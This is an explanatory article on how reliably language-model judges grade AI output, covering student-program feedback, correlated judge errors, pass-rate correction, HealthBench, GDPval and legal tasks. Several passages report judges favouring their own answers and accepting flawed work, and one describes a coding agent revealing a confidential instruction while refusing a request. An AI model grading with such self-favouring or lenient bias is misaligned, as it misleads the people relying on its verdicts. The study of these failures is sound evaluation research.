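Buzzard is less worried. In Live Science's *'Proof by intimidation'*, he points out that some papers have 20 authors, each of whom understands only one part. Mathematicians have also accepted computer-assisted proofs for decades. In 1976 a computer checked a very large number of cases to help prove that four colours are enough for any map. Confidence in that proof grew slowly, and a simpler one followed.

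The four-colour theorem supports only part of the reply, since the simpler proof also relied on a computer. The Riemann proof is a better example because a much shorter version and a 15-step outline appeared soon after the original. Famous theorems attract that kind of work, but most of the 722 manuscripts are less likely to. Infobae reports that Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of them AI junk that he would probably have deleted if a stranger had emailed them.

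Sundararajan objects to leaving researchers to check hundreds of unverified proofs without pay. Lean can do much of the checking, but people would still have to work out what the proofs mean and explain them. OpenAI has said it will fund workshops and conferences for this purpose, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, and Fakti.bg reports that OpenAI also plans to provide better explanations with future releases.

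## Tasks with several right answers: feedback on student programs

When a judge grades a proof, it can at least ask whether each step follows from the last. Comments on a beginner's program are harder to grade because many different comments can be right. Suppose a student has to exchange the values of `x` and `y` and writes

```
x, y = x, y
```

Suppose a student tries to swap two variables in Python with `a, b = a, b`, which leaves both unchanged. A teacher could tell the student to reverse the order on the right-hand side or to keep one value in a temporary variable, and both comments would be correct. A comment that Python can't assign two variables on one line would be wrong. Unit tests can show that the program fails, but they can't check whether a comment is good, so a person or a language model has to read the comment.

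*Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) tested how well language models judge feedback on student programs. Fourteen models each commented on 366 faulty Python programs that high-school students had written for 69 assignments. Each model then judged all the comments, including its own. Human experts labelled the comments of six models as valid or invalid. The published counts add up to 5,973 labelled comments, of which 453 (7.6%) were invalid. Most of the invalid comments made incorrect suggestions, and 91 referred to code that the student had not written.

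The label "valid" is generous, because about 16% of the comments that received it only suggested an improvement in code quality or gave inessential information, such as an explanation of what the code does. The study also did not count missed mistakes, so a model that made one correct comment and overlooked three errors would get a perfect score.

### How accuracy hides a bias towards acceptance

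Most of the judges correctly identified more than 96% of the valid comments but typically fewer than 25% of the invalid ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro identified the most invalid comments, 53.5%, but the fewest valid ones, 83.8%.

Overall accuracy hides this bias because so few comments are invalid. Take 1,000 comments, 925 of them valid, and a judge that recognises 96% of the valid ones and 25% of the invalid ones:

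| | Accepted | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 925 valid comments | 888 | 37 |
| 75 invalid comments | 56 | 19 |

The judge is right 907 times, an accuracy of 91%, but a program that accepted every comment would be right 925 times. With Gemini 2.5 Pro's rates, accuracy drops to 82%, even though it is better at distinguishing valid comments from invalid ones. Its Youden's index is 0.37, compared with 0.21 for the judge in the table. A developer who chose between the two by accuracy would pick the one that misses more bad comments. Balanced accuracy, the average of the two recognition rates, avoids this problem. It is 50% for accepting everything, 61% for the judge in the table and 69% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

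Part of the leniency may come from the set-up. Each judge also saw a corrected version of the student's program, written by the model whose comments it was judging. If that model's interpretation of the program was wrong, its correction could make a wrong comment look consistent. The judges were models from 2025 or earlier, and current models may be stricter.

Gupta and Joshi find in their survey that model-based checkers mostly err by accepting wrong answers, but they cite one scoring model for mathematics that accepted only 2.0% of wrong answers and rejected 39.2% of right ones. At the other extreme, some judges accept answers with no content.

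### Majority votes and vetoes

Jain and colleagues wanted to estimate what share of a new model's comments are valid without labelling them by hand. A single judge is a poor guide to this. For comments by Qwen Coder Plus, 92.8% of which were valid, the 14 judges' estimates ranged from 75.2% to 97.6%. The researchers compared several ways of combining the verdicts:

| Method | Error in percentage points |
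|---|---|
| Worst single judge | 17.6 |
| Majority vote | 14.8 |
| Majority vote after repairing missing verdicts | 4.8 |
| Four rejections are enough, after the same repair | 2.8 |
| Regression with five labelled sets of comments | 1.2 (an average) |

Each of the first four figures is the largest error on any of the six labelled models. Under majority voting, a comment passed if at least eight of the 14 judges accepted it. In 9.7% of cases a judge gave no usable verdict because its output was incomplete or in the wrong format. Missing verdicts didn't count towards the eight acceptances, so valid comments failed. Repairs such as matching misquoted comments to the originals reduced the share of missing verdicts to 3.5%.

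The rule that four rejections are enough is less sensitive to missing verdicts because they don't count as rejections. But Jain and colleagues chose four using the human labels, so the error on new models could be larger than 2.8 points.

The rule can estimate the pass rate accurately and still judge individual comments poorly. It accepted 69% of the invalid comments and rejected 4.5% of the valid ones. Among 1,000 comments with 75 invalid, it would accept 52 invalid comments and reject 42 valid ones. These errors nearly cancel, so the pass rate would be 93.5%, only one percentage point too high. That is good enough for comparing two models, but if the rule were used to filter comments, students would still see most of the invalid ones.

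Majority voting improves on a single judge only when each judge is right more than half the time, and these judges were usually wrong about invalid comments. If 14 independent judges each caught 25% of the invalid comments, a majority vote would catch only about 4%. The actual majority vote caught 19.2%, because the judges tended to reject the same comments.

This overlap makes the four-rejection rule less accurate. With 14 independent judges that each recognised 25% of invalid and 96% of valid comments, the rule would reject 48% of the invalid comments and only 0.2% of the valid ones. With the real judges, it rejected 31% of the invalid comments and 4.5% of the valid ones. Over a quarter of the invalid comments were accepted by all 14 judges, compared with about 2% if the judges were independent. No voting rule can distinguish an invalid comment that every judge accepts from a valid one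 with the same votes.

### How much several votes are worth

The finding that nine leading judges are worth about two independent votes comes from Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*. The number of effective votes is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\,\bar\varphi},$$

where *k* is the number of judges and $\bar\varphi$ is the average correlation between their errors. If the errors are unrelated, the correlation is 0 and *k* judges count as *k* votes. If all the judges make exactly the same errors, the correlation is 1 and they count as one.

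Kohli gave nine models from seven families 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it, or did neither. The correct label was the one most often chosen by 100 people. The average correlation between pairs of judges was 0.391, so the nine judges were equivalent to 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 independent votes. Adding more judges with the same average correlation could not raise this above 1 ÷ 0.391, or about 2.6.

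The panel's majority vote was right on 72.0% of the pairs, while the best single judge was right on 71.8%. Independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%. On two similar data sets, the panel did worse than its best member by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. The methods Kohli tried for giving better judges more weight closed at most 11% of the gap to independent voting, even when they could use the correct labels. He also cites another study in which a method that models the correlations between judges reduced errors by up to 25%, so better weighting can sometimes help.

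Some of the shared errors in Kohli's test may not be real errors. People disagreed strongly on a third of his sentence pairs, and several models may have chosen a defensible reading that most of the 100 people did not. But the nine judges were again worth only 2.0 votes on a different task, choosing the better of two responses.

Comparing a panel with its best member also somewhat understates the panel's value, because finding the best member requires labelled data. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports that the middle score of three judges never beat the most accurate judge and trailed it by up to 12.8 points, but it identified that judge from the same data it used for the comparison. A developer without labels might pick a bad judge, and a panel offers some protection against that. *GPBam* (2026), a benchmark of German public law exams, uses the middle of three scores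 because judges can differ in strictness. This limits the effect of one unusually harsh or lenient judge, but it can't correct a mistake that two of the three share.

Newer models are more accurate, but their remaining errors overlap even more. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026), GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 chose the better of two responses. Each was right on 91% to 93% of the pairs, but the correlation between their errors was 0.56, so their three votes were equivalent to 1.4 independent votes. Choosing judges from different companies did not help, because the errors of leading models from different companies were about as correlated (0.42) as those of three Gemini models (0.40).

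Hossain and colleagues added five small open models to a panel of six leading ones, which raised the number of effective independent votes from 1.9 to 3.8. Yet the mixed panel's majority vote was right on 91.5% of the pairs, less than the 93.3% that GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 reached on their own. The small models' errors were more independent, but they made many more of them. On a second data set, where the leading models were much less accurate, the mixed panel did best. The number of effective votes therefore measures how much the judges' errors overlap, not how often each judge is right.

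Ignoring the overlap can also make a comparison between two systems look more certain than it is. If ten judges vote on 100 pairs of responses, counting every vote separately gives 1,000 observations instead of 100. In one of Hossain and colleagues' tests, counting this way produced a statistically significant difference in 79% of samples, compared with 52% when they counted each pair once.

### Correcting a measured pass rate

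If a judge's error rates are known, simple algebra can correct its pass rate. Let *p* be the true share of right outputs, *m* the share that the judge accepts, *a* its false positive rate and *b* its false negative rate. The judge accepts a share 1 − *b* of the right outputs and a share *a* of the wrong ones, so

$$m = p(1-b) + (1-p)a = a + p(1-a-b).$$

Solving for *p* gives

$$p = \frac{m-a}{1-a-b}.$$

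The correction subtracts the false positive rate from the measured rate, then divides the result by one minus the sum of the false positive and false negative rates. This divisor is Youden's index, and the correction is impossible when it is zero.

For the judge in the table of 1,000 comments, *a* is 75% and *b* is 4%, so the divisor is 0.21. The judge accepts 94.4% of the comments, and the corrected rate is (0.944 − 0.75) ÷ 0.21, or about 92.5%. If a much worse model wrote valid comments only 80% of the time, the judge would still accept 91.8% of its comments. The two models differ by 12.5 points in the share of comments that are valid but by only 2.6 points in the share the judge accepts, so the correction has to magnify the measured difference.

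It magnifies mistakes as well. A one-point error in the measured rate becomes an error of almost five points. Errors in the assumed rates can matter just as much. The table keeps the measured rate at 94.4% and changes the assumptions:

| Assumed false positive rate | Assumed false negative rate | Divisor | Corrected pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 4% | 0.21 | 92.5% |
| 80% | 4% | 0.16 | 90% |
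| 75% | 2% | 0.23 | 84% |
| 75% | 6% | 0.19 | 102% |

Changing the false negative rate by two points moves the corrected rate from 84% to an impossible 102%. The effect is this large because most of the comments are valid. In practice, it is difficult to measure the false negative rate precisely enough. Even with all 953 valid comments by GPT-4o, a false negative rate of 4% has a margin of error of about 1.2 points from chance alone, which shifts the corrected rate by more than five points either way. With a better judge that accepted only 10% of invalid comments, the divisor would be 0.86, and a two-point error in the false negative rate would shift the corrected rate by only about two points.

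The regression that Jain and colleagues recommend applies this equation to all 14 judges and all 14 commenting models at once, which gives 196 measured pass rates. It estimates each commenting model's true share of valid comments and each judge's two recognition rates by finding the values that best fit the pass rates while staying close to the human labels where these exist. Without any labels, the largest error was 15.8 points. A high pass rate can result from lenient judges or good comments, and the two can't be distinguished from pass rates alone. The regression tended to overestimate the share of valid comments. With one labelled set of comments, the largest error fell to about the level of the best voting rule, and with five it fell to 1.2 points.

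Comparing the regression's error of 1.2 points with the four-rejection rule's 2.8 makes the regression look better than it is, because the 1.2 is the average of six errors, one for each set predicted from the other five labelled sets, while the 2.8 is the largest of six. The six models were also similar, with five of them between 92.8% and 95.4%. Guessing that each model matched the average of the other five, without using any judge, would have been off by 2.3 points on average. The judges and the regression together roughly halved that error. With four or more labelled sets, however, even the regression's worst result beat the best voting rule on the unrepaired data.

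Both the formula and the regression assume that a judge makes errors at the same rate on a new model's output as on the labelled output. This was not true of the judge in Gupta and Joshi's survey whose false positive rate rose from 32% to 83% with stronger models. If its false negative rate was 4%, correcting the new results with the old false positive rate would make a model that was right 70% of the time appear to be right 94% of the time. Labelling a small sample of each new model's output would help detect such a change.

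### What a reference answer changes

Correction is less risky when the judge is better, and a reference answer can improve the judge greatly. Krumdick and colleagues' results for pairs of answers also hold when the judge grades one answer at a time. On questions that GPT-4o could not answer correctly, its agreement with the experts (Cohen's kappa) was 0.16 without a reference, 0.13 with its own answer as the reference, and 0.81 with a human reference. On questions it had answered correctly, a human reference raised agreement only from 0.46 to 0.59.

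A model can write the reference, as long as it is right. Krumdick and colleagues also tried GPT-4o references that experts had confirmed as correct, which gave a kappa of 0.61, compared with 0.69 for human references. Checking a model's answer can take less work than writing one. But judges were more lenient towards their own answers than towards other models' answers, and using a judge's own output as the reference made this bias worse.

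Judges tend to be too generous when they have no reference. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) cites a study by Chalamalasetti and Vajjala in which judges without a reference gave wrong answers too much credit. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) tested 12 judges on responses to 5,000 prompts and found that their ratings clustered near the top of the scale. The paper attributes this to most responses looking good when seen on their own.

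A reference can also make a judge too strict. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* reports that judges that rely only on references give low scores to correct answers the references omit. Averaging several such judges doesn't help because they share the error.

*The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) concludes that giving a judge a reference answer helps if that answer is the only acceptable one and harms if it is one of many. On 500 test items, the judge's balanced accuracy was 0.645 without help, 0.852 with relevant knowledge and 0.919 with the reference answer. Part of the last gain is mechanical, because a correct answer to these items simply repeats the reference. For summaries, which can be written in many acceptable ways, the judge flagged more correct sentences as errors when given a reference summary, although the increase was statistically significant under only one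 of two scoring methods.

Comments on student programs are closer to summaries, in that several different comments can be correct. If the reference comment tells the student to reverse the order of `x` and `y`, a judge might reject the equally good advice to use a temporary variable. A verified list of the mistakes in the program would probably be more useful than a reference comment, because any valid correction has to address those mistakes. A rubric can serve a similar purpose.

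### Letting the judge abstain

A judge can also abstain when it is unsure. Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026), in *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*, developed a method for deciding when it should, and tested the method on factual questions. The user first chooses what share of wrong verdicts to tolerate, for example 10%. The judge then grades a set of answers whose correctness is known, and the software calculates the judge's uncertainty about each verdict from the probabilities it assigns to "true" and "false".

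The software keeps only verdicts whose uncertainty is below a threshold, which it sets as high as the tolerated error rate allows. Because the known answers are only a sample, it uses a cautious upper estimate of the error rate. If 5 of 100 kept verdicts are wrong, the observed rate is 5%, but the upper estimate at 95% confidence is 10.2%, slightly above a 10% limit.

When the judge is too uncertain about a new answer, the system searches the web and gives it the top three results. The judge tries again, with a separate limit on its uncertainty. If it is still too uncertain, it abstains and leaves the answer to a person. These are the shares of answers on which a small judge, Qwen3-14B, gave a verdict:

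| Tolerated share of wrong verdicts | TriviaQA, answers by Qwen3-8B | HotpotQA, answers by Qwen3-8B | HotpotQA, answers by Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 21% | 2% | 0% |
| 10% | 78% | 26% | 7% |
| 20% | 100% | 86% | 53% |

TriviaQA is the easier set of questions. The average error rate stayed within the limit in every test, but with a 5% limit the judge left nearly all of the harder questions to a person. With a 20% limit, web search raised the share of answers a smaller judge could grade from 7% to 82% on Natural Questions, another set of factual questions.

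The limit applies only if new answers resemble the ones used to set it. Badshah and colleagues repeated the web searches for two of the question sets about three months later and found that the error rates stayed within the limits, although many of the search results had changed. A bigger weakness is that, in the main results, another language model labeled the answers as correct or incorrect by comparing them with references. The method therefore limits disagreement with that model and doesn't count that model's mistakes.

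The method also doesn't correct a bias towards acceptance, because it counts wrongful acceptances and wrongful rejections together. In Jain and colleagues' data, where about 7.5% of the comments are invalid, a judge that confidently accepted every comment would satisfy a 10% limit on errors without abstaining. To protect students from bad comments, the limit would have to apply to the false positive rate, which can only be measured on invalid comments. After about 200 hours of labelling for five of the six models, Jain and colleagues had between 40 and 123 invalid comments for each model.

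## Medical advice and office work: rubric graders compared with professionals

Good medical advice can take many forms, so researchers often ask physicians to list what an answer should and should not contain, then have a language model check the answer against the list. HealthBench, which OpenAI built with 262 physicians, is a widely used test of this kind. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a similar Chinese benchmark, reports that HealthBench has 48,562 criteria across 5,000 conversations, with a median of 11 per conversation.

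Each criterion carries points, which are positive for desirable content and negative for errors and risks. Inspect Evals' *HealthBench*, which documents a public version of the test, illustrates the scoring with an invented case. A 45-year-old woman with type 2 diabetes is about to start insulin. She is scared of needles, worries about low blood sugar, and asks what she should know. The model's answer explains when to check her blood sugar, lists the symptoms of low blood sugar, and mentions that modern insulin pens have very fine needles. Three of the six criteria are:

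| Criterion | Points | Met? | Points earned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provides safety monitoring instructions | +7 | Yes | 7 |
| Addresses the fear of needles | +6 | Yes | 6 |
| Fabricates clinical information | −8 | No | 0 |

A judge model reads the conversation, the answer and one criterion, and decides only whether the answer meets that criterion. It repeats this for every criterion. The score is

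$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{points for all criteria met}}{\text{sum of the positive points}}.$$

The answer scores 13/13 (100%) on these three criteria. It would have scored 7/13 (54%) if it had ignored her fear of needles, and 5/13 (38%) if it had covered both topics but invented a symptom.

For a negative criterion, "met" means the answer contains the error. A judge that marks criteria as met too readily therefore gives too much credit on positive criteria and penalizes too much on negative ones.

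### GPT-4.1 compared with physicians

The original judge was GPT-4.1, which OpenAI tested on 29,511 cases, each consisting of a conversation, an answer and one criterion. 186 physicians made 60,896 judgments of these cases, usually two per case. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) reports that GPT-4.1 reached a macro F1 of 0.709.

F1 measures how well two graders agree on one verdict. For the verdict "met", it is

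$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{both say met}}{2 \times \text{both say met} + \text{only the judge says met} + \text{only the physicians say met}}.$$

Macro F1 is the average of the F1 scores for "met" and "not met", and it is 1 when the judge and the physicians agree perfectly. Because 77% of the physicians' verdicts were "met", a judge that always answered "met" would score 0.87 for "met" and 0 for "not met", giving a macro F1 of about 0.44.

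OpenAI concluded that GPT-4.1 agrees with physicians about as well as they agree with each other. Borgohain and Mariathas report that both kinds of agreement ranged from 55% to 75%. By their own count, the physicians were split in 22.5% of cases, and so unanimous in 77.5%. That is above the reported range, so the two figures must come from different measures.

The disagreement varied by theme. Physicians were split most often on whether an answer asked for missing information (30.0%), followed by emergency referrals (25.8%). They were split least often on whether an answer expressed the right amount of uncertainty (19.2%).

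A few unusually strict or lenient physicians do not explain the disagreement, since removing the votes of the seven with the most extreme grading habits lowered its rate by only 0.06 percentage points. Borgohain and Mariathas found that missing context or ambiguous wording in a conversation more than doubled the odds of a split, while questions without a clear medical answer had no effect. Test designers could therefore reduce disagreement somewhat by describing the patient better, but missing context explained only about 3% of the variation.

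The test covered 34 general criteria that physicians had agreed were important. Most of HealthBench's criteria are specific to one conversation, so the judge's error rate on them could be quite different.

*An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) describes a fairer way to compare the judge with physicians. Three senior physicians each grade 159 answers, and the researchers compare each physician's grades with the verdict of the other two, calling in a fourth if those two disagree. The judge passes if its macro F1 is at least the lower quartile of the physicians' scores, or if its 95% confidence interval includes their average. The second condition is too easy to satisfy because a smaller sample widens the interval, which makes a weak judge more likely to pass.

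### Strict judges, lenient judges and their scores

Ren (2026), in *MAM-AI*, tested five newer judges on 6,853 HealthBench cases. He needed one to evaluate an offline medical assistant for nurses and midwives in Zanzibar, which is still a research prototype. Counting "met" as acceptance, his results convert to these rates on the cases where physicians agreed. The macro F1 is calculated from the published rates:

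| Judge | False positive rate | False negative rate | Accuracy | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers "met" | 100% | 0% | 85% | 0.46 |
| Llama-4 Maverick | 55% | 4% | 89% | 0.74 |
| Nemotron-253B | 45% | 7% | 87% | 0.75 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 32% | 16% | 82% | 0.70 |
| GPT-5-mini | 31% | 19% | 79% | 0.68 |
| GPT-5 | 18% | 30% | 72% | 0.64 |

As with the comments on student programs, accuracy favors lenient graders. It ranks GPT-5 last of the five models, well below a program that always answers "met", and macro F1 also ranks it last. But Youden's index, which is one minus the sum of the two error rates, is 0.52 for both GPT-5 and GPT-OSS-120B, the highest in the table. GPT-5 is much stricter than GPT-OSS-120B but no worse at telling met criteria from unmet ones.

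Strictness still has a large effect on scores. If a rubric has only positive criteria and the judge's error rates are the same for all of them, an answer that meets every criterion would score about 70% on average with GPT-5 as the judge, and one that meets none would score 18%. With Llama-4 Maverick as the judge, the same answers would score 96% and 55%.

Ren chose GPT-OSS-120B, partly because anyone can download it and repeat the test. The model also marked criteria as met almost as often as the physicians did. The difference was 3.8 percentage points, compared with nearly 19 for GPT-5. Its average scores are therefore more realistic, but it still accepts a third of the unmet criteria. Its errors cancel out over thousands of cases, but that is little help to a nurse relying on its verdict about one piece of advice.

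Scores from different judges are therefore hard to compare. On a difficult subset of HealthBench, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 2% in OpenAI's paper and 20.5% when Inspect Evals repeated the test on 250 conversations with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Differences in the sample or the model's settings may explain part of the gap. Rankings can be more stable. *MedPsy* (2026), which presents a family of small medical models, reports HealthBench results from three judges. The scores varied with the judge, but the MedPsy models stayed in the same order.

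### Whether the criteria are right

A judge that applies every criterion correctly will still give a wrong score if the criteria are wrong. *GAPS* (2025) criticizes HealthBench for not linking its criteria to medical evidence, so nobody can tell whether a criterion reflects an accepted guideline or one physician's opinion.

Kaul and Khurshid (2026), in *Position*, argue that guidelines are not a fully reliable standard either, because they are summaries written by people and can hide uncertainty and differences between patients. A rubric based on guidelines would penalize a model for finding a better treatment than they recommend. Kaul and Khurshid want developers to use records of what happened to real patients after treatment. Such records could help determine which drug works better, but they would help little in judging whether an answer explained the drug clearly or asked the right question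 first.

Physicians also score badly on criteria that other physicians wrote. In OpenAI's tests, answers that physicians wrote without AI scored 13%, while the models of April 2025 scored 49%. This gap is not enough to conclude that physicians give worse advice, because completeness accounts for 39% of the criteria and physicians probably write shorter answers than chatbots. A rubric that awards a few points for each additional topic favours long answers, even if a patient would prefer three sentences.

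ClinConsensus instead sets a minimum score. Each of its 2,500 cases has 30 criteria, and an answer that meets fewer than ten gets no credit. This stops very thin answers from getting credit for a few easy criteria, but it doesn't catch an answer that meets most of the criteria and contains one dangerous mistake.

Criteria that are right in one country can also be wrong in another. *JHealthBench-L* (Hisada, Orimo and colleagues, 2026) adapted 79 HealthBench consultations for Japan. Some changes were simple, such as replacing a foreign emergency number with 119, but others affected the logic. In a case about cough syrup, substituting only the name of the Japanese product would have made the criterion penalise a correct statement about the product's ingredients.

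They then graded answers from 18 models with both the adapted criteria and a plain machine translation. On the criteria they had changed, 17.7% of the verdicts differed between the two versions. Grading the same criteria again changed 7.3% of verdicts, so the judge's inconsistency explains only some of the difference. The ranking of the models changed much less, with about 91% of model pairs in the same order under both versions. A developer who looked only at the ranking would have missed most of these errors, which matter to a patient in Japan who gets the advice.

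Hisada and colleagues had GPT-5.5 search the web and draft the adaptations with citations, which specialists then accepted or changed. The specialists rewrote only 4.4% of the criteria from scratch. Two other physicians reviewed every criterion without knowing where it came from. They objected to 5.0% of the model's drafts and 14.1% of the plain translations that the specialists had kept. The same two physicians graded model answers and agreed with each other on 75.6% of the criteria, close to the figure for HealthBench.

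### GDPval: which document would an expert choose?

A rubric is harder to write for a slide deck or a financial model, because much of the quality depends on how the parts fit together. OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) avoids rubrics. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote its 1,320 tasks, based on their own work in 44 occupations, from law and nursing to real estate. Each of the 220 tasks that OpenAI has published takes a professional nearly seven hours on average.

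For each published task, experts in the same occupation received the request, the supporting files, and unlabelled documents by a professional and by AI models. They ranked the documents and explained their choices. Each comparison took over an hour on average. The experts rated documents by Claude Opus 4.1, the best model at the time, at least as good as the professional's in 47.6% of comparisons. They may sometimes have guessed which documents were AI-written, because the researchers removed model names from the file names but left each model's style unchanged.

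Since this is slow and expensive, OpenAI trained a grader based on GPT-5 to imitate the experts' choice. Given two documents, it prefers one or declares a tie. The agreement between two verdicts is

$$\text{agreement} = 1 - |H - A|,$$

where *H* is the expert's verdict and *A* the grader's. Each is 1 if the model's document is better, 0 if the professional's is better, and 0.5 for a tie. The same verdict counts as full agreement, a preference against a tie counts as half, and opposite preferences count as none.

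On average, the grader agreed with the experts 65.7% of the time, and the experts agreed with each other 70.8% of the time. Tossing a coin would give 50%, so the grader was about 16 points above chance and the experts about 21. The grader therefore had roughly three quarters of the agreement beyond chance that another expert would provide.

The averages also include easy cases. Agreement was highest for the weaker models, because graders could more easily tell their documents from the professionals' and usually rejected them. GPT-4o won only 12.5% of its comparisons, so a program that always chose the professional's document would usually be right in those comparisons. The grader agreed less well with the experts on the output of strong OpenAI models, which Patwardhan and colleagues link to earlier evidence that models favour their own work. The average agreement of 65.7% therefore overstates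 the grader's reliability for choosing between two leading models, particularly if OpenAI made one of them.

Patwardhan and colleagues excluded 12 of the 220 tasks from these figures because the grader could not handle them reliably. Some need the internet, for example to find music, but the grader is offline. Three software tasks need programming languages other than Python. The grader is also poor at transcribing speech and recognising other sounds, and missing fonts may make a document render differently for the grader than it did for the expert. OpenAI still recommends human experts and calls the automated grader experimental.

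The experts' choices also have limits. OpenAI asked other experts to review tasks on which GPT-5's document had lost. In 23% of these ratings, they preferred GPT-5's document. They rated about 26% of the losses as unfit for use and about 3% as catastrophic, for example because of a wrong diagnosis or an insult to a customer. Their most common verdict was that the document was usable but weaker than the professional's. A win rate counts all these losses equally, so it doesn't measure how often a document would do serious harm.

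### LLM judges compared with lawyers

In law, *AppellateGen* (2026) compared an LLM judge with four legal experts on 50 AI-written appeal judgments. When the judge had to pick a category, as in a yes-or-no question, its agreement with the experts had a Cohen's kappa of 0.45. The paper calls this substantial agreement, but that value is usually called moderate. When the judge gave scores on a scale, their correlation with the experts' scores ranged from 0.45 for consistency with the facts to 0.77 for consistency with the verdict.

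A correlation shows whether the judge ranks the answers in the same order as the experts, but not whether its scores are too high, because adding ten points to every score would leave the correlation unchanged. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (2025), GPT-4o graded AI-written answers to the qualifying exam for Poland's National Board of Appeal. It gave every answer a higher mark than the examining committee did, even though it had the marking criteria and the correct legal analysis. GPT-4o and the committee agreed fairly well on style and language. They differed most on the use of legal provisions and the logic of the argument, where GPT-4o missed many of the weaknesses that the committee had noted. This is a small test of an old model, but the error matters because bad legal reasoning in a polished answer is the hardest kind of mistake for a client to spot.

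Other evidence is more favourable. In *BriefMe* (2025), a qualified reviewer, who was also one of the paper's authors, assessed grades for completed legal arguments and rated the LLM judge's grades above those of every human assessor. *GPBam* cites a study of German law exams in which combining three models' grades raised agreement with expert marks, measured by quadratic weighted kappa, by up to 0.15 over the best single model. That was the largest gain observed, and it required giving the models the full grading context. In the studies of student feedback and sentence pairs, panels of judges rarely did better than their best member.

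### What improves the checking of a rubric

Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, tested 18 judges on individual criteria for much longer outputs. They used 1,615 criteria for research reports and 843 for the records of coding agents. These records list every command and result, and average about 49,000 tokens (word fragments). Two groups of people labelled each criterion independently, agreed on 90.4%, and resolved the rest by rechecking the evidence.

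The best model judges did about as well as the human labelers. On research reports, Gemini 3.1 Pro had a balanced accuracy of 94.7%, while the human labels averaged 94.5% before disagreements were resolved. On coding records, GPT-5.4 reached 89.4% and the human labelers reached 90.5%.

These results are much better than those on HealthBench, and newer judges are not the only reason. The same judge, GPT-OSS-120B, had a balanced accuracy of 76% in Ren's medical test and 89% on the research reports. Peng and colleagues had removed criteria that were ambiguous, depended on subjective preference, or could not be decided from the available evidence, so the high scores apply to criteria that had already been made precise.

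The judges made two typical mistakes. Sometimes they accepted an output that satisfied only part of a criterion. In one example, a coding agent had instructions it was not supposed to reveal. It correctly refused to show a password, but cited one of those instructions as the reason. The judge marked the criterion as met because the agent had refused. In other cases, judges rejected outputs for lacking something the criterion did not require, such as particular wording.

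Peng and colleagues tried three common ways of using a judge, with six models and a fifth of the data:

- **Changing the prompt.** Telling the judge to require explicit and complete satisfaction raised Qwen3.5-27B's score on coding records by 11.8 points and GPT-OSS-120B's by 8.5, but lowered Kimi K2.6's by 9.2. On research reports, the effect ranged from −4.0 to +1.0. A prompt that works for one judge can harm another, so developers need to test it with the judge they intend to use.
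- **Checking several criteria at once.** This saves money, because the judge reads the long output only once. On research reports it made little difference. On coding records, every judge did worse with four or five criteria per call, often by more than ten points.
- **Asking the same judge repeatedly and taking the majority verdict.** This helped, especially on coding records, but most of the improvement came from the first three to five votes.

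A fifth of the coding data contains only about 170 criteria, so differences of a few points could be due to chance. But the losses from checking several criteria together are large and consistent enough to take seriously.

The errors of Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 overlapped by an average of 16% on research reports and 21% on coding records. If these figures are the share of two judges' combined errors that both made, they are higher than chance would produce, since two independent judges that each erred on 8% of criteria would share about 4%. The overlap still appears smaller than in the panels described earlier, perhaps because clear criteria leave fewer errors that all models tend to make. A vote among different models may therefore be more useful for precise criteria than for general judgments of quality.

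### Which criteria a formal tool can decide

Ordinary code can check some criteria without a language model. Suppose a clinic limits a drug to 4,000 milligrams a day, and a chatbot recommends 1,000 milligrams every four hours. That adds up to 6,000 milligrams a day, so a one-line program can reject it. But the program needs the right limit, which may be lower for a child or someone with liver disease. A physician or a judge model has to decide whether the patient's description suggests liver disease.

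Many criteria can be divided in this way:

| Criterion | What a formal tool can decide | What still needs judgment |
|---|---|---|
| The dose is safe | Whether the stated daily total exceeds a given limit | Which limit applies to this patient |
| The budget is correct | Whether the figures add up to the stated total | Whether the budget includes the right costs |
| The sources support the claim | Whether the cited article or court case is in a database | Whether it supports the claim |
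| The report is concise | Whether it has at most ten pages | Whether it leaves out anything important |
| The advice suits the patient | Whether it breaks a written rule, such as a known drug conflict | Whether it fits her condition, worries and circumstances |

The formal check is reliable only if its input is correct. If a language model extracts the dose from a paragraph and misreads "every four hours" as "four times a day", the program calculates 4,000 milligrams and accepts the advice. Amazon's checker has the same weakness, since its solver can apply valid logic to a faulty translation. Spreadsheets are easier to check because the numbers are already in cells.

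Having a program check some of the criteria would probably remove only a minority of the judges' errors, since judges tend to be best at the kinds of criteria a program could take over. On research reports, GPT-5.4's balanced accuracy was 95.1% for format, 93.3% for dates and numbers, 91.0% for facts and 86.4% for logic. Claude Sonnet 4.6 is an exception, with 95.2% for format but only 85.0% for dates and numbers, so it would gain more from a program that checked the arithmetic. A program also gives the same result each time and doesn't get worse when checking fifty criteria at once.

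Formal checks can also help before anyone grades the work. Patwardhan and colleagues told GPT-5 to turn its documents into images and inspect them, and to write small programs to check for blank pages, overlapping text and broken page limits. Black squares, which had been in more than half of its PDFs, disappeared. The share of PowerPoint files with serious formatting errors fell from 86% to 64%, and experts preferred GPT-5's documents five percentage points more often. The researchers credit part of the improvement to the model inspecting the images, so the programs alone would have helped less.

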